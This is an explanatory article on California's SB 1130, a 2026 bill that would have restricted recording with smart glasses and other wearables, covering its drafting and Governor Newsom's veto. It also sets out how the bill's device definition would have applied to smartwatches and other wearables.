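# Newsom's veto of SB 1130, California's bill on recording with smart glasses

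## Smart glasses, the complaints about them and the California bill

Senate Bill 1130 (SB 1130) was a 2026 California bill on recording other people with smart glasses and other wearable devices. It would have made some of those recordings a crime, banned disabling the light or sound that shows a device is recording, and required manufacturers to include such a signal. Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, a Democrat from Colton, introduced it in February as the Wearable Device Privacy Protection Act. Both houses passed it by wide margins at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30 because he thought its definitions were too broad and California law already contained some of its prohibitions. He agreed that invasive uses of the technology call for legislation, so the dispute is mostly about what the bill's wording covered, which depends largely on what the devices do and on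 the incidents that prompted the bill.

### What the glasses do and how many people have them

Smart glasses look like ordinary eyewear but have electronics in the frame. The market-research firm IDC defines them as eyewear with features such as audio, cameras and AI assistants, whether or not the lenses contain a display (IT-Online, *Smart glasses redefine XR market*, 2026). The best-known model, Ray-Ban Meta, has no display. Meta makes it with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. A wearer can take photos, record video, livestream, ask the assistant questions and have speech translated, all hands-free (Fortune, July 2026).

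The glasses leave the wearer's hands free, so the wearer can film people just by looking at them. Someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up, which people nearby can see and object to. A small light in the corner of the glasses' frame flashes during recording, but Columbia Journalism Review points out that many people do not know what the light means and may never notice it in a brief or hectic encounter.

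Some smart glasses, such as the G2 from Even Realities, a smaller maker, have no camera. The G2 also has no speakers, but it has a small monochrome display and offers real-time transcription, so it still picks up the speech of whoever is talking.

Smart glasses were already raising fears of covert recording more than a decade ago, when Google Glass launched. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 1130* (2026), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, dates the popularity of smart glasses to Meta's Ray-Ban Stories of 2021.

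The figure of 7 million sales that lawmakers had before them comes from EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026), which reported that the company sold more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025. Newer counts, for the first half of 2026, differ. The research firm Omdia counted 4.2 million pairs shipped worldwide, 127 percent more than a year earlier, with Meta responsible for 3.4 million of them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge past four million units in early 2026* (2026). Tang (2026), writing for the rival firm Counterpoint Research, put growth over the same six months at 263 percent in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*. Counterpoint also found that glasses without a display made up 96 percent of shipments and that Meta held 94 percent of that segment, according to Horne (2026) in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the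 last year*.

Counterpoint reports that shipments of glasses without a display in the first half of 2026 were 258 percent higher than in the first half of 2025 and 22 percent higher than in the second half. Applied to EssilorLuxottica's 7 million for all of 2025, those rates imply more than 6 million pairs in the first half of 2026, about 50 percent more than Omdia counted. That gap is too large to be due to rounding, so the firms must be defining the category differently or estimating Meta's shipments differently. Both agree that the market more than doubled in a year and that one company dominates it. The United States is the largest national market by Omdia's count, but none of these figures is specific to California.

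Growth in EssilorLuxottica's smart-glasses sales slowed to 20 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after sales nearly doubled in the second, according to Smirnova in *EssilorLuxottica bat les attentes au T3 malgré un ralentissement des lunettes connectées*. She lists privacy questions among the reasons the company's shares had lost about half their value in a year. The slowdown makes the production plans cited in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1130* (2026), almost 20 million pairs a year by the end of 2026, look optimistic. But Google plans to launch its own glasses before the end of the year, according to Lo Nostro in *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*. Even with slower growth, millions of people now wear a camera that others may mistake for ordinary glasses.

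### The incidents lawmakers cited

Reyes and her supporters based their arguments on a handful of press reports, which committee staff repeated in their analyses for members before each hearing. The reports differ widely in what they establish.

The most frequently cited incident happened in a waxing salon. Aniessa Navarro, an influencer, said in a 2025 TikTok video that the technician giving her a Brazilian wax at a European Wax Center in Manhattan was wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses, according to Vice's *Woman Accuses Tech of Wearing Meta Recording Glasses During Her Brazilian Wax*. Tom's Guide's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses under fire again after latest incident* reported that when Navarro asked about them, the technician said they were prescription glasses and were not charged. European Wax Center told the Daily Dot that it knew of the video and that an independent franchisee ran the salon.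 None of these reports shows that the glasses recorded anything, and California law would not have applied to a salon in New York. Consumer Reports nevertheless told legislators that this was exactly the kind of case SB 1130 addressed, because the client had no way to check what the technician told her. That describes her predicament fairly, but the bill prohibited recording and would not have stopped anyone from wearing the glasses to work.

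The BBC reported on men who secretly filmed women in public places and posted the videos online. According to Consumer Reports' summary, the videos went viral and brought the women embarrassment, unwanted attention and online harassment. 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women* retells one of the cases in more detail. The woman's phone number appeared alongside the video. By her account, callers then bombarded her, and men came to her workplace, repeated lines from the clip and demanded her social media details. Coffey described the same practice in *Hit on, then shamed* for the British newspaper The Independent.

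The California Federation of Labor Unions brought the restaurant cases to the legislature, citing a February 2026 New York Times article on "food influencers", who film their meals and the staff serving them for an online following. The federation said influencers had recorded workers and restaurant owners without their knowledge, and that one video, shot in Victorville without permission from workers or customers, drew 2 million views. Victorville is the only California location that the committee papers give for any of these incidents. In its letter, the federation also warned of harassment and said videos might expose immigrant workers to federal authorities or victims of domestic violence to their abusers, but it gave no examples of these harms.

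*SB 1130* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a March 2026 Wired article about influencers with millions of followers who use Ray-Ban Meta glasses to film their own attempts to pick up women on beaches and in nightlife districts. The analysis does not identify any of the women or give the number who knew about the camera.

Better evidence on those videos came in August, after the last committee hearing on the content of the bill. Joanne Gray, Milica Stilinovic, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston of the University of Sydney collected 350 Instagram videos posted between September 2023 and March 2026. They searched for hashtags and keywords common among pick-up artists and kept videos of unsolicited approaches to women in public or semi-public places. According to 404 Media, they found that harassment was more severe when the filming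 was more covert. They also found that 93.3 percent of the posts left comments open, and that viewers often used them to blame the women for being rude. Because the researchers searched specifically for this kind of video, their sample can be used to describe the genre but not to estimate how many owners of smart glasses behave like this. They also deliberately kept clips that looked staged, because they often could not confidently tell staged from real.

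The study helps explain why the platforms have not dealt with the problem themselves. Moderation systems look for nudity, threats and open abuse, whereas these videos appear to be ordinary social interaction, according to the University of Sydney's summary (2026). In July Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, promised to take down videos that harass people in this way, and Meta, which owns Instagram, removed some accounts. Almost a month later, 404 Media's reporter still easily found pages of such videos.

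Another complaint concerned Meta's own conduct. Consumer Reports told the legislature that the company had sent raw video from the glasses to contractors in Kenya, who saw users in the bathroom and having sex while labeling the video to train AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a federal lawsuit, filed soon after the first press report, alleged that Meta quietly passed users' footage to human workers overseas. SB 1130 did not regulate what manufacturers do with the footage they obtain.

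Many of the worst reported incidents happened on streets, on beaches or outside bars, but the bill would have banned recording only in certain areas inside places of business.

### What the bill would have done

The enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed and sent to the governor, is dated September 4, 2026; GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026) reproduces it in full. First, the bill would have banned using a wearable recording device to capture sound or video of another person without their explicit consent in any area of a place of business where they have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Consumer Reports gave restrooms, locker rooms, changing areas and medical examination rooms as examples. Second, it would have banned disabling a device's recording indicator (the light, sound or other signal that it is recording), and making, selling, buying or using technology meant mainly for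 disabling one. Third, from January 1, 2028, it would have banned making or selling a wearable recording device in California unless it had an indicator prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby.

The bill exempted police body cameras, hearing aids and other assistive technology that people with disabilities use in daily life. A separate clause protected people who film police officers and other public officials in public.

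The bill would have made unlawful recording and disabling an indicator misdemeanors, punishable by a fine of up to $1,500 per violation, up to a year in county jail, or both. Anyone who knowingly broke the rules on selling devices without an indicator or on the trade in disabling tools would have owed a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, with no jail term.

Reyes's original bill was much harsher. It made every offense a "wobbler", which California prosecutors can charge as either a misdemeanor or a felony. A conviction could have led to state prison, even for buying a gadget that switches off the light on a pair of glasses. Fines ran to $2,500, or $10,000 for people with earlier convictions under the same group of laws. Staff of the California Senate Committee on Public Safety noted that these penalties matched those in the state's eavesdropping laws, where the bill had placed its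 new offenses. They asked whether the recording ban belonged instead with an existing misdemeanor, secretly filming people who are undressed. They also asked whether the law should punish businesses for creating such technology, or only the people who misuse it.

### From introduction to the governor's desk

Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced the bill on February 17, 2026. Her office's announcement, *Reyes Proposes Clear Protections Against Secret Recordings Using Wearable Technology*, quoted her on secret recording: "We have an obligation as lawmakers to put a stop to it." It described a rule requiring explicit consent before any wearable device records people inside a place of business. The bill was narrower from the start, applying only where the person recorded could reasonably expect privacy. Someone who read only the announcement might have thought the rule covered a shop's whole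 sales floor.

The Senate Public Safety Committee passed the bill 5-1 on March 24. By the next hearing, on April 20, the bill had civil instead of criminal penalties for trading in disabling tools. At that hearing, the Senate's privacy committee voted 7-2 in favor, and Reyes agreed to limit the bill to devices "designed to be" worn. The earlier wording covered anything that "can be" worn, which could include a phone on a strap. The Appropriations Committee passed the bill 5-2 on May 14. Three Republican senators, Seyarto, Jones and Dahle, cast all the no votes in these committees.

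The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1130* (2026), written for the floor vote, shows that by late May the recording offense had been reduced from a wobbler, which can be charged as a felony or a misdemeanor, to a misdemeanor. It also cites the Appropriations Committee's warning that new court cases could bring unknown, possibly major costs. A May 22 amendment had limited the ban on disabling technology to products designed or marketed for that purpose, or likely to be used mainly for it. The calendar in CalMatters' *SB 1130* (2026) lists the bill on the Senate floor on May 27, and the Senate passed it 30-8.

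The Assembly broadened the bill in one respect and narrowed it in others. In April, the Senate's privacy staff had written that the bill left product design alone and sought only to shut down the market for disabling tools. The Assembly Public Safety Committee passed the bill 7-2, and the Assembly's privacy committee heard it on July 1. At the privacy committee's request, Reyes added the ban on making devices that have no indicator, so the bill now regulated design as well.

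Three rounds of amendments in August narrowed the bill. The version described in the July analysis had no exception for work headsets, and it would have let injured people sue under an existing law for the greater of $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages. The enrolled bill excluded ordinary wireless headphones and the headsets and radios that employers issue to staff. It protected manufacturers and software providers from liability for merely supplying a product or service. It also barred private lawsuits under the new section over the recording and tampering offenses, so the people recorded would have had to rely on a prosecutor.

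The Assembly passed this version 57-14 on August 30, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29-10 the next day. The bill reached the governor on September 9. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1130 passed both houses with more votes than that, but legislators who vote for a bill do not always vote to override a veto, and overrides are rare in California.

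### Who was for it and who was against

The Assembly committee's July list of supporters had four organizations: Consumer Reports, the privacy group Oakland Privacy, the California Federation of Labor Unions and California Civil Liberties Advocacy. CFT, a union of teachers and other school employees, had also backed the bill in the Senate. Supporters argued, as the labor federation put it, that California's recording laws are based on the assumption that people can see a recording device or will get some notice of it, and that glasses with a camera in the frame undermine that assumption.

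Consumer Reports published a short statement supporting both the consent rule and the ban on tampering with indicators. In a longer letter to the legislature, it also argued that the state's "peeping-tom" law did not clearly apply to smart glasses, because the law covers concealed cameras and a camera on someone's face is not generally hidden. The organization saw the bill as a first step and urged legislators to turn next to facial recognition, which Meta was reportedly planning to add to its glasses.

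The opponents were business groups: TechNet, an association of technology executives; the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber); the Computer and Communications Industry Association; and the California Restaurant Association, which joined the others in June. They argued that the bill's definitions were so loose that it threatened ordinary people, and companies with no control over their customers, with criminal penalties for harmless uses of common devices. The restaurants were worried about the earpieces waiters use to coordinate. These now send data over WiFi, and on a literal reading of the June text each one was a wearable recording device.

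In their joint letter of June 17, TechNet (2026) and its allies said they shared Reyes's aim. They did not object to penalties for people who knowingly make, sell or use technology that disables an indicator. They asked for a list of the specific situations in which recording without consent is illegal, instead of the general test of a reasonable expectation of privacy.

The letter predates the August amendments, which met several of its demands by excluding employer-issued headsets, protecting manufacturers and removing private lawsuits. Reyes did not meet all of the opponents' demands. The enrolled bill defined "place of business" and "capture" but left "reasonable expectation of privacy" for the courts to define. It also kept a test that the letter had called unworkable, the "primary purpose" test for disabling tools.

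## The veto and the reasons Newsom gave

Newsom vetoed SB 1130 on Wednesday, September 30, 2026, three weeks after it reached him and on the last day he could act on the year's bills. A California governor who vetoes a bill returns it to the house where it started, here the Senate, with a letter giving his objections. Except for spending items, he cannot strike parts of a bill and sign the rest. An objection to one definition was therefore enough to stop all of SB 1130, including any parts Newsom would have accepted on their own.

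### What Newsom accepted and what he disputed

Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that there was a problem. Sataua (2026), in *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*, quotes him as writing that reports of invasive uses of the technology "demand a legislative response". This is a substantial concession because it implies that he thought existing law was inadequate.

His main complaint was that the bill covered too many devices. According to the Associated Press' *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*, he found the definition of a wearable recording device too broad. He wrote that including certain smartwatches and other commonly worn devices that can record could create "significant confusion and unintended consequences". Many smartwatches have a microphone for calls, dictation and voice memos, though few people think of a watch as a recorder.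 Whether the enrolled bill covered such watches depends on the wording of its device definition and exceptions.

Neither press account explains who would have been confused, or about what. For example, a watch owner might not have known whether dictating a note in a locker room, with other people talking nearby, was now a crime. Or a manufacturer might not have known whether a watch with a microphone needed a recording indicator by 2028. A redraft could solve one of these problems without solving the other.

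Sataua reports that Newsom also pointed to existing laws that make it a crime to record people in places where they reasonably expect privacy, or to record confidential communications without consent. Under California law, a confidential communication is a conversation that a party reasonably wants kept among those taking part.

### The breadth objection

Breadth and duplication are separate complaints, and either could be right while the other is wrong. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument from breadth runs as follows:

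1. SB 1130's rules apply to every wearable recording device, as the bill defines that term.
2. The definition includes certain smartwatches and other commonly worn devices that can record.
3. Applying the rules to those devices could cause significant confusion and unintended consequences.
4. A bill with that defect should not become law, even if its aim is sound.

Therefore, SB 1130 should not become law as written.

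Anyone can check step 2 against the bill's text. Step 3 is a prediction that does not follow from step 2 alone. A watch can record a patient's conversation in an examination room just as glasses can, so covering watches is a fault only if the rules would have interfered with ordinary, harmless uses of watches. Step 4 is a judgment about how much imprecision a governor should tolerate in a bill with a good aim. A supporter could answer that the indicator requirement would not have taken effect until January 1, 2028, which left the legislature time to correct it. That answer is weaker for the recording ban, which had no such delay and carried a possible jail term.

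### The duplication objection

The argument from duplication has different premises:

1. It is already a crime in California to record people in places where they reasonably expect privacy.
2. It is already a crime to record a confidential communication without consent.
3. Between them, these crimes include the recordings that SB 1130 would have banned.
4. A second ban on the same conduct adds little or no protection.

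Therefore, California does not need SB 1130's recording ban.

Newsom's argument depends on an assumption he did not state, that the "peeping-tom" law applies to smart glasses. Consumer Reports had already questioned this in its letter to the legislature. If Consumer Reports is right, the law Newsom relied on does not cover some recordings made with smart glasses.

Supporters can also dispute step 4. According to the Associated Press, Reyes meant her proposal partly to clarify how the law applied to smart glasses, so some overlap was intentional. A clear rule about a new device may help a salon manager or a police officer who would otherwise have to work out how an older statute applies. But where an older law clearly applies, a second offense can complicate prosecution. The bill's digest on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site lists the existing penalty for secretly recording a confidential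 communication as a fine of up to $2,500, imprisonment, or both, and prosecutors can charge it as a felony. SB 1130's offense was only a misdemeanor, with a lower maximum fine. If someone recorded a conversation in an examination room, a prosecutor might have had to choose between the two.

### How the two objections fit together

Newsom's objections that SB 1130 duplicated existing law and was too broad can both apply to its recording ban only if the ban repeated existing law in its central cases and went too far in less typical ones. If California already punishes every recording the bill would have banned, whatever the device, then covering smartwatches would not have made any new recording illegal, and the breadth objection would matter only for the rules on indicators. If the bill would have made some lawful smartwatch recordings crimes, then the ban did more than duplicate existing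 law.

Newsom's objections also apply to different amounts of the bill. All of the bill's main rules depend on its definition of a device, so if that definition is too broad, the rules are too. The objection that the bill duplicates existing law applies only to the recording ban, because the two laws Newsom cited punish people for recording, and neither requires manufacturers to put a light on glasses.

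Neither the Associated Press nor Sataua reports that Newsom objected to requiring an indicator, or to the penalties, the exemption for assistive technology, or the clause protecting people who film public officials. The one example they report him giving concerns which devices the bill covers. They report no examples involving its other defined terms, "capture" and "place of business".

Newsom's reported objections do not include the bill's test of a reasonable expectation of privacy. TechNet and its allies had asked Reyes in June to replace that test with a list of specific situations. Newsom would have struggled to ask for the same change, because he relied on existing law that uses much the same test.

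### The reactions

Meta gave the clearest response to the veto itself. The company promoted the benefits of its glasses and cited a program that gives them to blinded veterans, who use them to read documents and identify objects. A spokesperson said that the technology was still in its "early days" and that Meta would continue to prioritize privacy. The program shows what the glasses can do, but it is a poor argument against SB 1130 because the bill exempted people with disabilities who use such devices for daily living.

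TechNet, whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, argued that the bill duplicated existing law. Its executive director, Robert Boykin, said that California already had extensive laws on unlawful recording and that SB 1130 was "not the right approach". He described the bill "as currently written", so he may have been commenting before the veto. In their joint letter in June, TechNet and the other business groups had focused more on the bill's loose definitions. Both of Newsom's objections therefore resembled arguments the opponents had made. This does not show that lobbying decided the veto, since a government lawyer could have raised the same objections independently.

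The Associated Press also quotes Reyes as saying that "whatever we can do" to protect people's right to privacy, "we have to do". At the end of the legislative session, she had called the stories about smart glasses "enough to cause alarm". In both remarks she argued for acting quickly, but she did not address the governor's complaints about the text. Her office did not respond when Sataua asked whether she planned to reintroduce the bill or had discussed a revision with the governor's office.

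Justin Brookman, director of technology policy at Consumer Reports, gave as a reason for a new law that recording is harder to notice with smart glasses than with a phone or a camera. People who do not know they are being recorded cannot object at the time and may never report it. A ban on recording, old or new, does little for them unless the device gives some warning. Brookman's point supports the indicator requirement more than the recording ban, and Newsom did not answer it by appealing to existing law.

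Almost four weeks after the veto, Fortune asked the governor's office whether Newsom would support a narrower proposal. The office referred the magazine back to the veto message, which it said "speaks for itself". Anyone drafting a new bill therefore cannot tell from the reply whether Newsom would have signed SB 1130 if it had excluded smartwatches, or would still have rejected it for repeating existing law.

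### Earlier technology vetoes

Newsom had combined agreement and objection in a similar way before, and the closest parallel is his veto of AB 1064, a 2025 bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering AI chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Newsday (2025) reported that Newsom wrote that he strongly supported the goal, but that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. TechNet had campaigned against that bill too and, according to StateScoop, had complained that its definition of a companion chatbot was too broad.

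With AB 1064, however, Newsom specified the unintended consequence he feared, which was that a company unable to guarantee a chatbot's behavior would stop offering it to minors. Readers can judge whether that is likely. In the smartwatch example, at least as the press quotes it, he identified a device that SB 1130 might cover but didn't say what would go wrong as a result.

Newsom also offered more in place of AB 1064 than in place of SB 1130. Hours before he vetoed AB 1064, he signed a law requiring platforms to remind users that they are talking to a chatbot. In the veto message, he promised to develop a bill on children's AI safety the following year, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). When Fortune asked about smart glasses, his office made no comparable offer, and he had little time left in office to fulfill one.

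Newsom raised almost the opposite objection when he vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reported his complaint that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". His concern with SB 1130 was that he thought it included devices that mostly were not dangerous. In both cases he objected to how the bill sorted the technology, which was by size and cost in SB 1047 and by whether a device is worn and can record in SB 1130.

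Wiener called the veto of SB 1047 a setback for oversight of powerful companies. A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which dropped much of the earlier bill and focused on requiring AI developers to disclose their safety practices. Something similar happened with workplace AI. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required human review when AI tools made disciplinary and firing decisions, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). In 2026, he signed a law that bars employers from relying "solely" on automated systems for those decisions (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *These new California laws test whether we still set the national agenda*). So when Newsom has objected to a bill's breadth, he has sometimes been willing to sign a narrower one.

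Such revisions can take much longer. Assemblymember Ash Kalra told LAist that his bill on foreign labor contractors took seven years. Newsom had vetoed a similar measure, and Kalra got Newsom to sign the new one by limiting it to farmworkers.

Newsom signed other bills regulating technology in 2026. The Los Angeles Times counted more than 10 new laws meant to protect young people from social media, AI and addictive features such as autoplay. Newsom also signed SB 951, which requires employers to give 60 days' notice before AI-related layoffs. Reyes wrote both SB 951 and SB 1130. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) shows that SB 951 passed on August 31 by the same 29-10 vote as SB 1130.

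Newsom vetoed about one in ten bills in 2026, a smaller share than in 2024. He signed more than 1,000 and vetoed 120, according to CBS News' *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit* (2026). In 2024 he vetoed nearly 16 percent, according to CalMatters (2025).

### Why the legislature did not override the veto

The final text of SB 1130 passed with 29 votes in the Senate and 57 in the Assembly, slightly more than needed to override Newsom's veto. An override required 27 votes in the Senate (California State Senate, *Governor’s Vetoes*, 2025) and 54 in the Assembly, so it would have failed if three of those senators or four of those Assembly members had declined to vote for the bill again.

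Precedent also made an override unlikely. CalMatters reported in 2024 that none had succeeded since 1979. Democrats controlled both houses throughout Newsom's time in office, and a Democratic legislator who wants a governor of the same party to sign other bills has little reason to defy him over one. Most vetoes stand without an override vote. According to LegiPlex, for example, Newsom vetoed one Senate bill in October 2025, a month after 32 senators had voted for the final version. In March 2026 the Senate marked the veto as sustained and struck the bill from its file, and the entry lists no vote count.

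The time for overriding the veto of SB 1130 has run out. Legislators have 60 calendar days, not counting joint recesses, to consider a veto, and they lose the chance when the two-year session ends, according to the California State Assembly's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024). The state constitution ends each session on November 30 of the even-numbered year, so the last possible date was November 30, 2026. An attempt was even less likely because both houses had finished their regular business around the start of September, and members would have had to return to Sacramento in the middle of an election campaign.

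Reyes or another legislator would have to introduce a new bill in the session that opens on December 7, and it would go to a different governor. On November 3, voters chose Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former state attorney general, to succeed Newsom (Kuang, *It's official*, 2026). Becerra expects to take office on January 4, 2027 (CBS News, *Becerra prepares to take office as California governor, with budget challenges looming*, 2026). Newsom's objections do not bind Becerra, but the business groups that opposed SB 1130 can make the same arguments to him.

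## Which devices the bill covered

SB 1130's main rules all used the same definition of a wearable recording device. Newsom was right that the definition included some smartwatches, because it covered any watch that can save a voice memo or carry a call. The recording ban would hardly have affected watch owners, but starting in 2028, every such watch sold in California would have needed a recording indicator, wherever its owner used it.

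### The definition

SB 1130 would have defined the devices it covered in a new section of the Penal Code, 632.8. The enrolled text on GovBuddy covers devices designed "to be worn on or attached to the body", rather than held in the hand, that can either record sound or video or "transmit sound or video to another device or to the internet".

The bill classified a device by its design, not by how a particular owner used it. Camera glasses counted as a wearable recording device even when they were lying on a locker-room bench, and a phone didn't become one when someone hung it on a neck cord. The test is harder to apply to devices that people both hold and wear, such as action cameras, the small rugged cameras that surfers and cyclists use. Makers sell these with handles as well as chest straps. A prosecutor could argue that the maker intended people to wear the camera, and the owner could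 answer that the maker intended them to hold it just as often.

The recording condition covered any device that could record, whatever its main purpose. A step-counting watch met it if the watch could also save a voice memo. Sound alone was enough, so glasses without a camera, such as the Even Realities G2, would have met it if they send the speech they pick up to a phone for transcription. The condition also covered transmitting, so a maker could not have argued that its glasses fell outside the bill because only the wearer's phone stored the video.

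### The exclusions

The bill's definition of a "wearable recording device" excluded a police body camera only while a public officer or peace officer was using it on duty. The same model worn by a private security guard would have been covered.

The bill also left out headsets, two-way radios and similar devices that an employer provides and an employee uses in the normal course of work. Because "similar" is open to interpretation, a restaurant that gave its waiters smart glasses to read orders from might have argued that they were similar to a headset, though headsets and radios are for talking and camera glasses do much more. An employer who deliberately recorded customers through such a headset would have had to tell them but would not have needed their consent under this bill. In a medical examination room, for example, a nurse wearing her own smart glasses would have needed the patient's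 explicit consent to record, while a clinic recording through a headset it had issued would only have had to inform the patient. California's older law on confidential communications might still have required consent.

The definition also excluded "traditional wireless headphones or earphones". Most wireless earbuds would otherwise have met it, because they have a microphone and send the wearer's voice to a phone. The bill did not define "traditional". The exclusion presumably covers earbuds that play music and handle calls, but not earbuds with a camera. It is less clear whether it covers earbuds that translate or transcribe the conversation around the wearer.

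The bill included hearing aids and other assistive technology in its definition but exempted certain uses of them, such as hearing ordinary sounds, communicating, or managing daily life with a disability. *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI*, a critique that the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute published while the bill was on Newsom's desk, argued that this left the law unclear for consumer glasses with several uses. The same pair may amplify a companion's voice for someone with an auditory disorder and then film the room. The exemption would have depended on what the wearer was using the glasses for at that moment, which would be hard for a bystander or a police officer to tell.

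### How the definition narrowed

Reyes's text of February 17 covered any device that "can be worn on or attached to the body" and that could record or "transmit data received by the device". The data could be of any kind, so on a literal reading even a heart-rate band with no microphone was a wearable recording device. The following week PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, pointed out that the definition was broad enough to cover body cameras and smartwatches with microphones.

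TechNet named smartphones, tablets and action cameras in its first objection, which the Senate Public Safety Committee's March 24 analysis quotes. Before a hearing on April 20, Reyes agreed to replace "can be worn" with "is designed to be worn", and she made the change on April 22. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1130 (Reyes)* (2026) says she agreed after concerns about how people could interpret the definition, but does not say who raised them. The new wording met much of TechNet's complaint, since ordinary phones and tablets are designed to be held.

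TechNet and its allies seem to have accepted this. In their June 17 letter, they no longer mentioned smartphones, and they complained of "body-mounted tablets" instead of tablets in general. They still listed action cameras, and they added the earpieces and headsets that restaurant staff use.

The bill gained an exclusion for police cameras in June. The exclusion is missing from the Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis of May 26 but appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130 (Reyes)* (2026), which describes the text of June 25. The Assembly committee's summary says the definition "does include" such cameras, which is almost certainly a misprint. The change did little to address the business groups' objections. TechNet's letter described the amendments up to then as responses to other stakeholders. On July 1 CCIA (2026), the computer-industry association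 that had co-signed the letter, still objected that the definition covered headsets, action cameras and body-mounted cameras.

The business groups did better in August. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) records an August 13 recommendation to pass the bill with amendments, including an exception for employment. That month Workplace Privacy Report, a blog by the law firm Jackson Lewis, quoted the revised definition, which added the words "rather than held by the user", covered devices that transmit "sound or video" instead of "data", and excluded employer-issued headsets. The blog suggested that legislators may have added the words about holding to exclude smartphones.

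Replacing "data" with "sound or video" took heart-rate bands out of the definition, but an earpiece that sends a waiter's voice over WiFi would still have counted as a wearable recording device because it transmits sound. The exclusion for employer-issued headsets solved this problem for restaurants. The exclusion for ordinary headphones was probably added last, on August 21 or 26, because it is in the enrolled text but the blog does not mention it.

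Neither action cameras nor smartwatches ever got their own exclusion. The legislature mostly fixed the examples that lobbyists gave it, and none of the industry statements from March, June and July named a watch, the device Newsom singled out in September. Reyes had some warning from PPC Land's early reading and from the Senate privacy committee's April analysis, which cited Newsom's veto of AB 1262, a 2022 bill on voice recordings by smart speakers. Newsom had argued then, too, that the bill risked unintended consequences and would confuse consumers.

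### Six devices under the final text

The table applies the enrolled bill's definition to six devices. An AI pendant is a small microphone on a cord or clip that picks up conversations so that software can transcribe or summarize them.

| Device | Designed for wearing, not holding? | Can record or send sound or video? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart glasses with a camera | Yes | Yes | Yes |
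| Smartwatch with a microphone | Yes | Yes, sound | Yes, if it can save recordings or carry calls |
| AI pendant | Yes | Yes, sound | Yes |
| Action camera on a chest strap | Open to dispute, since people also hold it | Yes | Unclear |
| Phone in a shirt pocket | No | Yes | No |
| Earbuds with a camera | Yes | Yes | Probably, since they are hardly "traditional" earphones |

SB 1130 would not have applied to phones, although a phone in a pocket with its lens above the edge can film a changing room about as discreetly as glasses can. CEI made this its main example of how the bill regulated a technology instead of a harm. Supporters can answer that a legislature may start with the devices that are hardest to notice, and that people usually have to hold a phone up to film. The second point holds for most filming, but a phone can record a conversation while hidden in a pocket.

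A few words added in August made it unclear whether the bill covered action cameras. Before then, it covered a camera designed to be worn on a chest strap even if people also held it. Afterwards, the camera's owner could argue that "rather than" limited the definition to devices meant only, or at least mainly, for wearing. The enrolled text did not settle which reading was right. Body-mounted tablets more clearly fell outside the definition, because a tablet is designed to be held and the harness is an accessory.

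Newsom's phrase about other commonly worn devices fits several products that the industry statements did not mention. Virtual-reality headsets have cameras and microphones, and the bill excluded only headsets that an employer provides for work. The small wireless microphones that lecturers and video makers clip to their collars also met both conditions, as did children's watches that can call a parent. Few people would expect a bill about secret recording to cover these devices, although each can be used to record secretly.

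### What the recording ban meant for watch owners

A watch's owner would have broken the recording ban only by using the watch to capture another person's sound or video in a private area of a business, without consent and intending to store it or send it to someone else. The ban would not have covered wearing a watch into a gym's locker room to time a workout, or recording a voice memo on the street.

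Calls are the most likely source of trouble. Suppose a shopper answers a call on her watch in a fitting room, and the microphone picks up the customer in the next cubicle. The watch has then collected another person's voice and sent it to a third person, which fits the bill's definition of capture. She could argue that the bill banned operating a device "to capture" someone's sound, which suggests a purpose, and that her purpose was to talk. But the section did not otherwise mention intent, so this defense might have failed.

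SB 1130 would not have applied if the same shopper had answered on her phone, because she would have been holding the device rather than wearing it on her wrist. Treating identical calls differently is a fair example of the confusion Newsom predicted, but watch owners would not have been in much danger. A prosecutor would have had to hear about the call, decide that it was worth a criminal case, and prove that the customer next door reasonably expected privacy. The customer could not have sued under the new section.

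The ban on disabling indicators applied everywhere, not only in private areas, and even when no one had made an unlawful recording. CEI objected to this for wearables in general, and the objection is stronger for watches than for glasses. Someone who covers or cuts the recording light on camera glasses usually wants to hide that they are filming, but watch owners routinely silence their watches before a meeting or a film. If a manufacturer had used a chime as its indicator and silent mode turned the chime off, switching to silent mode might have counted as disabling it, a misdemeanor with a possible jail term. The manufacturer could have prevented this by using a light, or a chime that silent mode left on.

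### Why the sales rule was the bigger problem

The sales rule applied to the device, so a covered watch would have needed a prominent indicator even if the buyer never wore it in a changing room or a clinic. None of the limits that protected watch owners under the recording ban applied to the sales rule.

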